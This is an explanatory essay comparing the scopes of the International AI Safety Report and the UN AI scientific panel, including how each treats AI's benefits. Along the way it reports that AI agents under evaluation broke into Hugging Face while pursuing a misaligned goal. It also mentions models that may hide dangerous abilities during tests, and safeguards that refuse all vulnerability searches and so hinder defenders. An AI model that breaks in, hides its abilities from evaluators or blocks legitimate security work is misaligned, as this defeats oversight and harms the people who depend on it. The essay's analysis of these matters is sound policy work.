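# Whether a Scientific Assessment of AI Safety Should Also Report AI's Benefits

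## Two scientific reports on AI and where they differ

Two international groups of experts report to governments on what researchers know about artificial intelligence (AI), but their instructions differ. One produces the *International AI Safety Report*, which is about risks. Its first version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), told readers not to expect a comprehensive assessment of AI's effects on society, including its benefits. The other group, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has a broader scope. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025), which set up the panel, asks for assessments of the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI.

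Both groups write scientific assessments, in which appointed experts summarise existing research for governments without prescribing policy. To write about cyberattacks, for example, the experts collect published tests and records of incidents, judge how reliable they are, and note where researchers still disagree. Their main readers are ministers, officials and diplomats, many of whom have no experts in their own countries to consult. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models.

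The UN panel calls its work "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, illustrate the distinction. In the latest edition of the Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that developers cannot recall such a model after release and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. They add that these models are valuable for research and business, particularly to people with few resources. A minister drafting rules needs to know both the risks and the benefits, but the experts leave the minister to decide whether to restrict the release of these models.

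The UN panel says proactive investment is needed in the languages and cultures that current AI systems leave out, and it calls a UN-based platform a promising option for talks between AI developers, states and scientists. Neither remark is binding, but a reader could fairly take both as advice.

### The International AI Safety Report

The Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments attending wanted a shared account of the risks of advanced AI so that institutions could respond in proportion to how likely and severe those risks are. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, has chaired the report from the start.

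Governments are involved in the project but do not write the report. For the first version, 30 countries, the European Union and the UN nominated an Expert Advisory Panel of academics and civil servants. Its members read the drafts, as do senior researchers, civil society groups and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the independent writers decide whether and how to use it. The secretariat is in the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and includes staff from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded.

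Three versions have appeared so far. The interim report of May 2024 had 75 contributing experts. The first full edition followed in January 2025, ahead of the AI Action Summit in France. That date comes from *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a web page of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The second full edition came out in February 2026, in time for a summit in India, with guidance from more than 100 experts. In it, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN's new panel. They list China among the countries that nominated advisers, but no longer the United States, whose Department of Commerce supplied a member in 2024.

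### The UN panel

Governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI inside the UN. The General Assembly established the panel on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325. The resolution provides for 40 members, with no more than two from any one country or institution. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments, and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their judgement. The General Assembly gave the panel a broad mandate but excluded military uses of AI.

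According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join, and the General Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the panel's secretariat, but the UN does not review or approve its findings.

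The members must give the General Assembly one summary report a year. They present it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting of governments and other interested parties, and they may add thematic briefs on single subjects. Their first report came out on 1 July 2026, days before the first Dialogue opened in Geneva. They had about three months to write it, which is one reason to take the word "preliminary" in its title seriously. The report represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point.

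The first thematic brief followed on 21 September. It covered a break-in that summer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The intruders were AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human oversight, and OpenAI was evaluating them at the time. The next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*. The General Assembly may then reconsider the panel's terms of reference during its eighty-second session.

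Bengio thus chairs one body and co-chairs the other, and several other people have had roles in both. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, both members of the UN panel, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. Hoda Heidari, another member, helped write the 2024 interim report, and Balaraman Ravindran represented India on its advisory panel. Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee on that advisory panel.

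Different leadership alone therefore cannot explain the difference in scope, although Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the Safety Report and is one of 40 members of the UN panel. The reports' instructions seem to explain more of the difference. A summit about safety commissioned the Safety Report, and the General Assembly included opportunities in the UN panel's mandate. The instructions probably don't explain all of it, because the Safety Report's own team narrowed the scope further in 2026 after consulting widely.

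### Risks, benefits, opportunities and impacts

The General Assembly did not define the three nouns in its mandate, and experts use them loosely. For example, the UN panel writes that the "potential benefits" of AI are enormous, though "opportunities" would be the stricter term. The distinction is useful because a measured benefit is a different kind of finding from a possible one. The examples in the table all come from the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

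| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The chance of a harm combined with how severe it would be | A patient who speaks Tigrinya could come to serious harm, because machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" |
| Benefit | A good outcome that someone has observed or measured | AI helped to screen over 600,000 people in India for a diabetic eye disease and, with follow-up care, saved thousands from preventable blindness |
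| Opportunity | A good outcome that is possible but not yet realised, and that usually depends on further conditions | AI therapists that work more independently could help patients, if researchers first establish how to use them safely |
| Impact | Any effect on people or society, good or bad | Employment of US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms |

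Risks and opportunities are things that may happen. A benefit has already happened, so its counterpart is a documented harm. The Safety Report uses "risk" for both documented harms and uncertain future ones. A reader who compares its risks with a list of measured benefits is therefore partly comparing forecasts with records.

The two reports also differ in the technology they cover. The Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as a chatbot that drafts letters, writes software and answers medical questions. The UN panel focuses mainly on general-purpose AI but also considers task-specific systems, which do one job in one field, such as screening for eye disease. Some of the benefits in the UN report therefore come from technology outside the Safety Report's scope, regardless of whether it aims to report benefits.

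### The evidence dilemma

Governments need evidence to act, but it may arrive too late for action to help. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma, and the UN panel uses the term too, citing their work.

AI capabilities change faster than researchers can collect and judge evidence of what new systems do to people. A government that acts early may entrench an ineffective or harmful rule, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. In 2025, for example, several AI companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, though the tests had not established that they would. The companies released the models with additional safeguards, which they had to choose before anyone knew how large the danger was.

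Scientific assessments can go out of date for the same reason. Working from research published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, by which they meant AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Seven months after they published, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the break-in at Hugging Face and found that three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal (one that people did not intend), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The two findings are compatible, because people did stop the agents, the panel defines loss of control somewhat more loosely, and it does not predict a severe case. But an official who relied only on the February edition would have lacked important evidence by the autumn.

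Evidence of AI's benefits can also be slow to arrive. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that scientists cannot yet say with confidence whether productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to gains across an economy. A government that promotes AI because it expects these wider gains is also acting before the evidence is in, although Bengio and colleagues describe the dilemma in terms of risks.

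### The question and two answers

A scientific assessment of AI safety could be a risk-only report or a joint account of risks and benefits. A risk-only report contains findings on harms and ways to reduce them, and might mention that benefits exist without assessing them. A joint account also contains findings on benefits, whether or not the experts weigh them against the risks. The Safety Report is close to the first model, and the UN panel's mandate points to the second.

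## What including benefits can mean

Experts who agree to include benefits in a report may still disagree about what they have agreed to. There are at least four degrees of inclusion:

- Acknowledgement: the experts state that AI has benefits but present no findings about them.
- Context: they describe a benefit where readers could not understand a risk or a safeguard without it.
- Parallel account: they present findings on benefits in their own right, with the evidence and its limits, alongside findings on risks.
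- Net weighing: they combine benefits and risks into one judgement of whether something is worth doing.

A risk-only report can contain acknowledgement and context. It becomes a joint account once the experts add a parallel account of benefits.

Bengio and colleagues give a typical acknowledgement of benefits in the executive summary of the latest Safety Report. They write that general-purpose AI "can also deliver significant benefits" and mention healthcare, scientific research and education. An official who reads this learns that benefits exist, but not how large they are or who receives them.

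People who object to including benefits often have only one degree of inclusion in mind. One critic might argue that earlier diagnoses and lost jobs cannot be measured on a single scale. That is a reason to avoid net weighing, but experts could still report both figures side by side. Another might doubt that security researchers can judge claims about crop yields. This counts against a parallel account, and against any weighing that relies on one, but the same researchers could still point out that a restriction on AI would slow down security repairs, which is well within their field. The complaint that a one-line acknowledgement is useless to officials does not apply to a parallel account.

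Some objections apply more widely. If readers take any mention of benefits as reassurance, even one sentence could do some damage, though a whole chapter would presumably do more.

### Finding vulnerabilities in Firefox

AI that finds software vulnerabilities is a good test of the four degrees. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit to break into a computer or steal data, but a developer who finds it first can repair it.

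The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the web browser Firefox received roughly 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. The panel's source is *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, an account by three staff members of Mozilla, which develops the browser. Claude Mythos Preview is a model that the AI company Anthropic made available only to selected organisations.

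Mozilla's engineers direct the model to one part of Firefox's code, tell it that the code contains a bug, and ask for a test case that triggers the bug. The software around the model runs each test, so the engineers can discard claims they cannot reproduce. Early experiments with older models produced too many false alarms to be practical on a large scale. The work still takes many people. More than 100 contributed code, and someone has to repair each bug carefully.

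The panel's totals match Mozilla's, but its summary of them needs two corrections. The panel describes a "1,000% surge" in the rate of vulnerability discovery. That would be an elevenfold increase, but April's 423 fixes were 14 to 21 times the monthly totals for 2025. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) puts the 2025 average at 21.5 fixes, and the April total is nearly 20 times that. The figures also count fixes Mozilla shipped, not vulnerabilities it discovered. Mozilla's engineers had already begun searching with an earlier Anthropic model, and monthly fixes had reached 60 to 70 in February and March. Some of the April fixes probably repaired bugs found before April.

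Based on Mozilla's figures, its AI system found about 345 of the 423 bugs, or roughly four in five. Mozilla says Claude Mythos Preview found 271 that the developers fixed in Firefox 150, the main release that month. Outsiders reported 41. Mozilla's staff found the other 111, about a third with the same model, a third with other AI models, and a third by methods such as fuzzing, which means feeding a program unusual inputs until it fails. Outsiders may have used AI as well. Mozilla credits three vulnerabilities to a research team at Anthropic, and Mozilla (2026) notes in its security advisory for Firefox 150 that researchers used Claude to find at least one of them.

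It is harder to say how much safer this made Firefox's users. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Ordinary browsing can trigger a high-severity bug, but the browser has layers of defence, so an attacker usually needs to combine several bugs to take it over. Mozilla generally doesn't test whether a bug would work in a real attack. The measured benefit is therefore a large number of repairs. A fall in successful attacks would matter more to users, but Mozilla gives no figures for that. April may also be a poor guide to later months, since a first search through old code clears a backlog, which here included a 20-year-old bug.

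Experts who accepted all these facts could still write very different findings. The wording in the table is illustrative and comes from neither report.

| Degree | Finding | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | AI systems can find software vulnerabilities, which helps attackers to break into computers. These systems also have legitimate uses. | Evidence on attacks |
| Context | AI systems can find software vulnerabilities, which helps attackers to break into computers. Developers can use the same systems to repair vulnerabilities first, as Mozilla did in April 2026. Safeguards that block all such searches would hinder repairs. | Evidence on attacks, and enough evidence on repairs to show that the safeguard has a cost |
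| Parallel account | Benefit: Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes for Firefox in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025, and its AI system found about four in five of the bugs. Nobody has shown whether attacks on users fell. Risk: AI systems can also turn known flaws into working attacks, and one model did so for the Linux kernel, the core software of most servers. The effect on the number of real attacks is uncertain. | Separate evidence on repairs and on attacks, with the limits of each |
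| Net weighing | AI systems that find vulnerabilities prevent more harm than they cause, so wider access to them is worthwhile. | Estimates of the attacks prevented and the attacks enabled, on a common scale |

The Firefox figures are far from enough for the net weighing. Experts would need to know how many attacks the repairs prevented and how many attacks AI made possible elsewhere. They would then have to decide how many stolen passwords are as bad as one hospital losing its records. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that it was uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more from AI. Mozilla's results are newer and encouraging for defenders, but they come from one well-staffed organisation with early access to a restricted model.

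The two international reports treat this subject more similarly than their instructions suggest. The mandate of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers opportunities, but the panel used the Firefox figures as context for a risk, in a box headed "Dangerous cybercapabilities of frontier artificial intelligence". Bengio and colleagues also provide context, writing that defenders can use AI to find and patch vulnerabilities first, and that overly aggressive safeguards can hamper defenders.

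### Whether the word "safety" settles the matter

One way to decide what belongs in a safety report is to define "safety". *Safety aspects* (2014), also known as Guide 51, has a widely applicable definition, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the guide for people who write technical standards. It defines tolerable risk as the level of risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". The guide's first edition similarly defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm".

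These definitions support an argument for including benefits. All products carry some risk, so a person who calls a product safe must mean that the remaining risk is tolerable. What people tolerate depends partly on what they get in return. For example, patients accept side effects from a cancer drug that they would not accept from a cough sweet. Calling something safe therefore presupposes a view of its benefits, and readers cannot form that view from a list of harms. ISO/IEC come close to this argument when they list suitability for purpose and cost-effectiveness, along with the values of society, among the things that can determine tolerable risk.

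The argument has limits because benefits are only one influence on what risks people tolerate, and a society may refuse some risks however large the benefits. It is also harder to apply to general-purpose AI. One model may draft letters in an office and suggest drug doses in a clinic, so there is no single level of tolerable risk for the model as a whole. For systems that store electrical energy, IEC likewise advises defining intolerable risk case by case.

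The main reply is that experts can estimate risks without declaring anything safe. ISO/IEC separate risk analysis (identifying hazards and estimating the risk) from risk evaluation (determining whether the risk exceeds the tolerable level). Experts who stop after the analysis don't need to assess the benefits. They might estimate how much a model helps a novice write malicious code, and leave ministers to decide how much of that help the public should accept. ISO/IEC even discourage the words "safety" and "safe" where they add no useful information, because readers may take them as a promise that there is no risk. For example, they prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". By that standard, "AI Risk Report" would be a better title for the Safety Report.

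This reply works for most of what the Safety Report contains. Bengio and colleagues define risk without referring to benefits, as ISO/IEC do. They define a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, without mentioning what is tolerable. But they go beyond analysis when they call current risk management techniques "improving but insufficient", and when they write that developers cannot yet reduce failures to the level that many high-stakes settings require. Both statements presuppose a standard for what is enough, which may depend on benefits. A clinic with no specialist might reasonably accept more errors from an AI system than a hospital with ten.

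ISO's risk management standard, ISO 31000, defines risk much more broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and notes that an effect can be positive, negative or both (ISO, 2018). On this definition, a report on the risks of AI would also have to cover its opportunities. However, ISO wrote the standard for people who manage risks in organisations, where the organisation's objectives determine whether an effect is good or bad. For example, the events of April 2026 furthered Mozilla's objectives but set back anybody who had been secretly exploiting the bugs. Governments do not share a single set of objectives for AI, so experts who adopted this definition would first have to choose whose objectives count.

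One ISO definition allows a risk-only report, but another seems to rule it out, so governments will have to choose a report's scope on other grounds.

### Cases where benefits and risks are hard to separate

AI used for defence is one such case. Defence here means computer security, because military uses are outside the UN panel's mandate. When Mozilla repairs a bug before an attacker's AI system can find it, the repair reduces a risk from AI. The repair also has a benefit unrelated to AI risk, because it protects users from human attackers, who may have had 20 years to find the bug without AI.

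Experts can include such a repair in a risk-only report as a form of risk management. Bengio and colleagues do this when they list AI-enabled cyber defences among the ways to counter AI-enabled attacks. Experts would have no similar reason to include an AI system that screens people for eye disease. A risk-only report with context will therefore include benefits that counter harms from AI but may omit much larger ones, so its selection is not a guide to which benefits matter most.

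A safeguard that makes a product less useful can also create new risks or take away benefits. If a model refuses every request to look for vulnerabilities, developers will repair fewer of them and attackers will have more to exploit. That is a new risk, and ISO/IEC warn that a measure against one risk should not create another intolerable one. In another case, the same refusal might only prevent a student from learning how browsers work, which is a lost benefit but not necessarily a harm.

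Strictly, a risk-only report could leave the student out. But Bengio and colleagues write that measures to limit manipulation by AI would likely curtail some beneficial educational, emotional and commercial uses. Mentioning these losses seems right, because an official who reads only about a safeguard's effect on harm could wrongly assume it has no serious drawbacks.

Safeguards do not always make a product less useful. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a randomised trial of AI help with mathematics among nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. When practising, students with an ordinary AI chatbot did 48% better than students without AI. Students with a safeguarded tutor, which guided them with hints and step-by-step reasoning, did 127% better. In a later assessment, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, a problem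 the safeguarded tutor reduced. Experts could present the trial as evidence of a benefit or as evidence that a safeguard works, so it would be odd to leave it out of either kind of report.

Helping one group can harm another. A security fix protects people who install it, but details of the bug can show attackers how to target people who have not yet updated, so Mozilla usually keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months. In 2026 it published a small sample early because it wanted other developers to start using the method that had found the bugs. It accepted some extra risk to its users who were slow to update in order to help people who use other software.

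The same problem arises on a larger scale in AI's effects on work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that AI may narrow differences in skill among people doing the same task while widening the gaps between firms, between countries, and between capital and labour. In a parallel account, experts might list the narrowing as a benefit and the widening as a risk, and readers could miss that both come from the same change. Net weighing could hide more, because the total can be positive while one group loses badly. "Impact", the neutral third term in the panel's mandate, suits these cases better, as long as the experts report who gains and who loses.

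## What the International AI Safety Report leaves out and lets in

Bengio has presented every edition of the International AI Safety Report as a report about risks, but each new edition has reworded the scope statement, and the 2026 edition also cut the list of risks. Every edition includes some benefits, and the latest includes more than a minister would expect from its executive summary.

### The scope statement in three editions

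In the interim report of 2024, Bengio and the other experts wrote that they did not aim to "comprehensively assess all possible societal impacts" of general-purpose AI, including its benefits. The word "comprehensively" leaves them free to discuss some benefits, and in the executive summary they name one kind they meant to cover, the "beneficial use of general-purpose AI to mitigate risks". This would include an AI system that finds a bug in a browser before an attacker does, but not one that helps a teacher plan lessons.

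Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, described the same edition differently in her foreword, calling it an effort to build a shared understanding of the "opportunities and risks" of advances in AI. Lee Jong-Ho, the South Korean science minister, was more accurate in his own foreword, writing that the experts focused on capabilities, risks and technical methods for reducing risks. The experts had full discretion over the content, so their scope statement is a better guide to what the report covers. Still, Donelan's government had commissioned the report, and she presented it as something close to an account of both opportunities and risks. Governments' views of the edition differed, and Ireland put a complaint about its tone on record.

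The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) has almost the same disclaimer, preceded by more praise. The experts write that AI helps individuals and organisations to be more effective "most of the time, in most applications". This does more than acknowledge benefits, because it is a claim about how often AI is useful, and they offer no evidence for it at that point. The claim also covers every type of AI, although they restrict the report to general-purpose AI.

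The opening pages of the 2026 edition do not include the disclaimer. Bengio and colleagues only briefly acknowledge AI's benefits there, with the caveat that useful applications have spread "at highly uneven rates globally", and then turn to the risks. The press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report also acknowledges "immense potential benefits" before it states the focus on risks.

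The older wording was more useful to officials in one respect, because it made clear that an assessment of the benefits was missing. An official who reads only that the experts focus on risks has to infer that.

### The narrowing to emerging risks

The 2025 edition had 13 sections on particular risks, and the 2026 edition has eight. In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues list bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright among the issues they no longer address. The 2026 table of contents also omits the earlier sections on market concentration and the global divide in AI research and development. The new edition adds a section on human autonomy, which covers AI companions (chatbots designed to engage users emotionally).

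The International AI Safety Report traces the idea of emerging risks to the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued after the 2023 summit. The declaration emphasised that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI, including misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity risks. But it also recognised AI's wider effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, so the experts could have cited it to support their earlier, broader scope.

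One of the two reasons Bengio gives for the change in his foreword is that uncertainty about emerging risks is high, which makes rigorous analysis of them especially valuable. Analysing these risks is a sensible use of scarce expertise. An official can ask a power company how much electricity a data centre uses, but has nobody to ask how likely a future model is to hide dangerous abilities during a test. In the introduction, Bengio and his co-authors add that the evidence dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is most limited.

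High uncertainty does not fully explain what the experts kept, however. The International AI Safety Report says that some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, now have robust empirical evidence behind them, yet it still gives these harms a section. It also calls the evidence on how AI augments human capabilities "inconclusive", so some benefits would qualify if uncertainty were the only test. Bengio's reason helps to explain why the experts dropped copyright, but not why they kept benefits outside the scope.

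His other reason is that a narrower report complements other efforts, including the UN panel. Whatever the merits of dividing the work this way, the timing was awkward. The new edition came out the same month the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, so the experts were leaving subjects to a group that had not yet met. An official who wanted an international scientific assessment of AI and privacy that spring would have had to use the 2025 edition.

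Complementing the UN panel is nonetheless the reason that extends most naturally to benefits, because the panel's mandate includes opportunities. Bengio doesn't make that argument, and the broader concerns that he and his co-authors say they are leaving to others are mostly other kinds of harm.

The Safety Report's team had also kept to risks between editions. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl argued that a single annual report could not keep up with the field, and announced the first of two "Key Updates" to the 2025 edition. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025), that update appeared in October 2025 and covered capabilities and their implications for risk. The department's *Second key update* (2025), from November, is about technical safeguards and risk management. Going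 by these titles, the team thought new capabilities deserved an early update because of what they might mean for risk, though the same capabilities might also have meant new benefits.

### Benefits in the body of the 2026 edition

The 2026 edition has three chapters, on capabilities, risks and risk management. None is about benefits, but all three mention them, usually because the experts could not explain the subject properly otherwise. The table sorts the main examples by the four degrees of inclusion and notes what remains of each in the three-page executive summary. Everything in the table comes from Bengio and colleagues.

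| Subject | A benefit the experts report | Degree | In the executive summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current capabilities | In some studies, software developers complete certain tasks 20–30% faster with AI | Parallel account | Sectors named, no figures |
| Manipulation | Conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories | Context | Absent |
| Cyberattacks | Defenders can find and patch vulnerabilities before attackers use them | Context | A remark that defenders may benefit too |
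| Biological and chemical weapons | The same capabilities could speed up drug discovery and improve diagnosis | Context | Absent |
| Labour markets | Most experiments in real workplaces find productivity gains of 15–30% | Parallel account | Possible new jobs, but no productivity gains |
| AI companions and mental health | Specialist chatbots bring small-to-moderate improvements in managing depression | Parallel account | Absent |
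| Open-weight models | They help researchers and businesses, particularly those with few resources | Context | Present |

Under the heading "Current capabilities", the International AI Safety Report gives what amounts to a parallel account of AI's benefits, with evidence and caveats. It says that AI systems can list possible diagnoses more accurately than physicians in specific simulated settings, and that researchers have used AI to design new proteins for medical use and then validated them in a laboratory. It also says that the diagnostic systems lack the reliability and consistency that real clinics need. In one study it cites, AI slowed experienced programmers down by 19% on complex coding tasks, although software developers believed it was making them more productive.

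The International AI Safety Report comes closest to covering risks and benefits together in its section on labour markets. The section's title changed from "Labour market risks" in 2025 to the more accurate "Labour market impacts" in 2026. The report says that four months after the release of ChatGPT, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings there by 5.2%. It also says that demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose by 24%. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment, but other research found declining employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

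Some of these effects are hard to classify as benefits or risks. According to research that Bengio and colleagues cite, automating the more expert tasks in a job lowers the skill it requires, so more people can find work in it but wages fall. Automating the simpler tasks raises wages but reduces the number of jobs. Whether either change is good for someone depends on whether they already have the job or are trying to get it. The experts also say that the gains currently go mainly to high-income workers in cognitive jobs.

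The International AI Safety Report also gives both sides on AI companions. Some studies associate heavy use with loneliness, emotional dependence and less contact with other people. Others find that chatbots reduce loneliness, or find no measurable effect on emotional dependence or social health. The report lists round-the-clock availability as a benefit of specialist mental health chatbots, but warns that both specialist and general models respond inconsistently to simulated prompts about suicide.

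In the section on manipulation, one result is evidence of both a risk and a benefit. Researchers had 2,190 people discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI system for three turns. Belief in the theory fell by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still there two months later. A public health official might want to use such a system against rumours about vaccines. The report lists the result among estimates of how well models can manipulate people, and notes that it is arguably an example of beneficial persuasion. The note is context in the sense used here, because without it a reader could read the whole 16.5-point drop as harm.

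Context often comes without numbers, which can be a problem, as in the section on biological and chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues describe a choice between restricting biological AI tools and actively supporting them for beneficial purposes. On the dangers, they cite one study which found that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those were fully open source, and another which found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. They also say that AI could accelerate drug discovery and support medical research, but not by how much. An official who has to make the choice therefore cannot learn from the section how much benefit a restriction would give up. The experts may still have judged the danger correctly, and good figures for the benefits may not exist.

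Drug development also appears among the mitigations in that section, where the experts call using AI to improve pathogen detection and to develop vaccines and drugs "likely a key mitigation strategy". This follows the practice they announced in 2024 of including beneficial uses that reduce risks. The benefit is very large, but it is included only as a defence against biological attacks and outbreaks, so a cancer drug would not count.

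The experts leave much of this out of the executive summary. They write that a small share of people who use companion apps show increased loneliness and reduced social engagement, but omit the studies that found the reverse. They mention declining demand for early-career workers but not the productivity gains. Some loss is inevitable when compressing well over a hundred pages into three, and a summary of a report on risks should put risks first. But ministers are more likely to read the summary than the chapters, so they will get a narrower view of the evidence than the full report gives.

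The 2026 edition is therefore more accurately described as "risk-focused" than "risk-only". "Risk-only" is accurate for its aim and nearly accurate for its executive summary, but the body describes benefits alongside risks in at least three places. The body is still not a joint account in the sense of the UN panel's mandate, because the experts did not set out to find AI's most important benefits. They discuss a benefit when it bears on a capability, a risk or a safeguard. They also avoid weighing benefits against risks overall. The closest they come is asking whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, which they leave open.

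### Whether managing risks lets people enjoy the benefits

All three editions include an argument linking AI's benefits to its risks. In 2024 and 2025, the experts wrote that people could enjoy AI's benefits safely only if its risks were managed appropriately. This is close to true by definition, since enjoying something safely means enjoying it with the risks under control.

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues make the stronger claim that misuse, malfunctions and systemic disruption "can erode trust and impede adoption", and that AI will not realise its full potential unless risks are managed effectively. Two ministers, Clara Chappaz of France and Peter Kyle of the United Kingdom, had made a similar point in their joint foreword to the 2025 edition: "There will be no adoption of this technology without safety: safety brings trust!" Kanishka Narayan, the British minister who wrote a foreword in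 2026, also expected the shared effort to build trust and enable adoption.

If the claim is right, it is a good answer to people who complain that a report on risks neglects the benefits. Even a government that cared only about economic growth would want to read about risks, because managing them would bring growth sooner. But the claim is about how people behave, so it needs evidence. The executive summary has no references for this or any other claim. The chapters on capabilities and risks contain relevant findings, but they are mixed.

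The best support concerns reliability. Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems have become more reliable and, as a result, have seen much greater commercial deployment, but that unreliability hampers the use of even leading AI agents in many contexts. This makes sense in medicine or finance, where one error can do serious harm and somebody has to check every output. In computer security, AI tools have no standard quality assurance, so defenders in critical sectors find it difficult to adopt them, while attackers can use whatever works. Better testing would plausibly lead more defenders to use these tools, which would protect people.

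Among ordinary users, however, adoption has grown quickly without much trust. The experts report that consumer trust in AI is still low on average. Yet ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 200 million to 700 million in a year, and by mid-2025 about 46% of US workers were using general-purpose AI, up from 30% in December 2024. By July 2026, over a billion people were using conversational AI every week, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Chappaz and Kyle's statement is false if taken literally. Adoption might still have been faster with more trust, and in these two chapters the experts cite no study that tracks trust and use before and after an incident.

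These findings may be compatible because people need little trust to let a chatbot draft an email they can read before sending, while a hospital needs much more before it lets a system recommend a dose. If so, managing risks would make more benefits possible mainly in high-stakes settings, where the largest benefits may well be.

How much a risk discourages adoption probably also depends on the kind of risk. When a system makes mistakes, the customer suffers and has a reason to stop using it. When a criminal clones somebody's voice to defraud a relative, the victim may never have used AI, and an office worker who uses a chatbot to summarise documents has no obvious reason to give it up. Bengio and colleagues note that many of AI's harms fall on third parties, which weakens companies' incentives to prevent them. For the same reason, misuse should discourage adoption less, unless the public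 or its government reacts against AI as a whole.

Many obstacles to adoption have little to do with safety. Small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack technical expertise, computing infrastructure and money for integration, and a safer model would not change that. Some other obstacles are forms of risk management. Healthcare AI systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and training before they are widely used. The delay may be worthwhile, and doctors may not use a system without approval, but managing the risk still delays the benefit.

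The experts' account of competition also counts against the claim. They write that a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. If safety reliably brought customers, companies would lose less by being cautious. This is not decisive, because a scandal at one company may damage trust in all of them. Each company would then have too little reason to be careful, even though the industry would gain from it. That would be an argument for government action and would support a version of the claim, but someone would have to show that a scandal at one company does damage trust in the others.

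More trust in AI is not always better. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, those with more favourable attitudes towards AI were less likely to correct its mistakes. Bengio and colleagues also cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with AI. A campaign that raised trust without improving the systems could therefore do harm. Governments should want trust that matches how reliable a system is, which will sometimes mean less use.

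Adoption is also a poor measure of benefit. The programmers whom AI slowed down had adopted it, so they would have counted as a success in an adoption survey. To show that managing risks unlocks benefits, the experts would need to show that people use AI more or better as a result, and that they are better off for it. They would need findings on who benefits and by how much, which the scope of the Safety Report does not require them to collect. The claim is a reasonable argument for managing risks, particularly where unreliable systems keep hospitals and security teams from using AI. It is a weaker defence of leaving benefits out of the assessment, because it depends on evidence about benefits.

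## How the UN panel reports opportunities beside risks

Governments require the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess AI's opportunities. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel devotes one of seven domains mainly to benefits and reports benefits and harms together in two others. It writes much less about benefits elsewhere, especially in the domains on security and democracy. Its main finding about benefits is that the gains from AI are real but depend on skills, infrastructure and institutions that many countries lack.

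### How "opportunities" entered the mandate

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI began as a proposal from the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of experts that UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up in October 2023. According to the panel's FAQ, the group proposed both a scientific panel and a global dialogue in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024).

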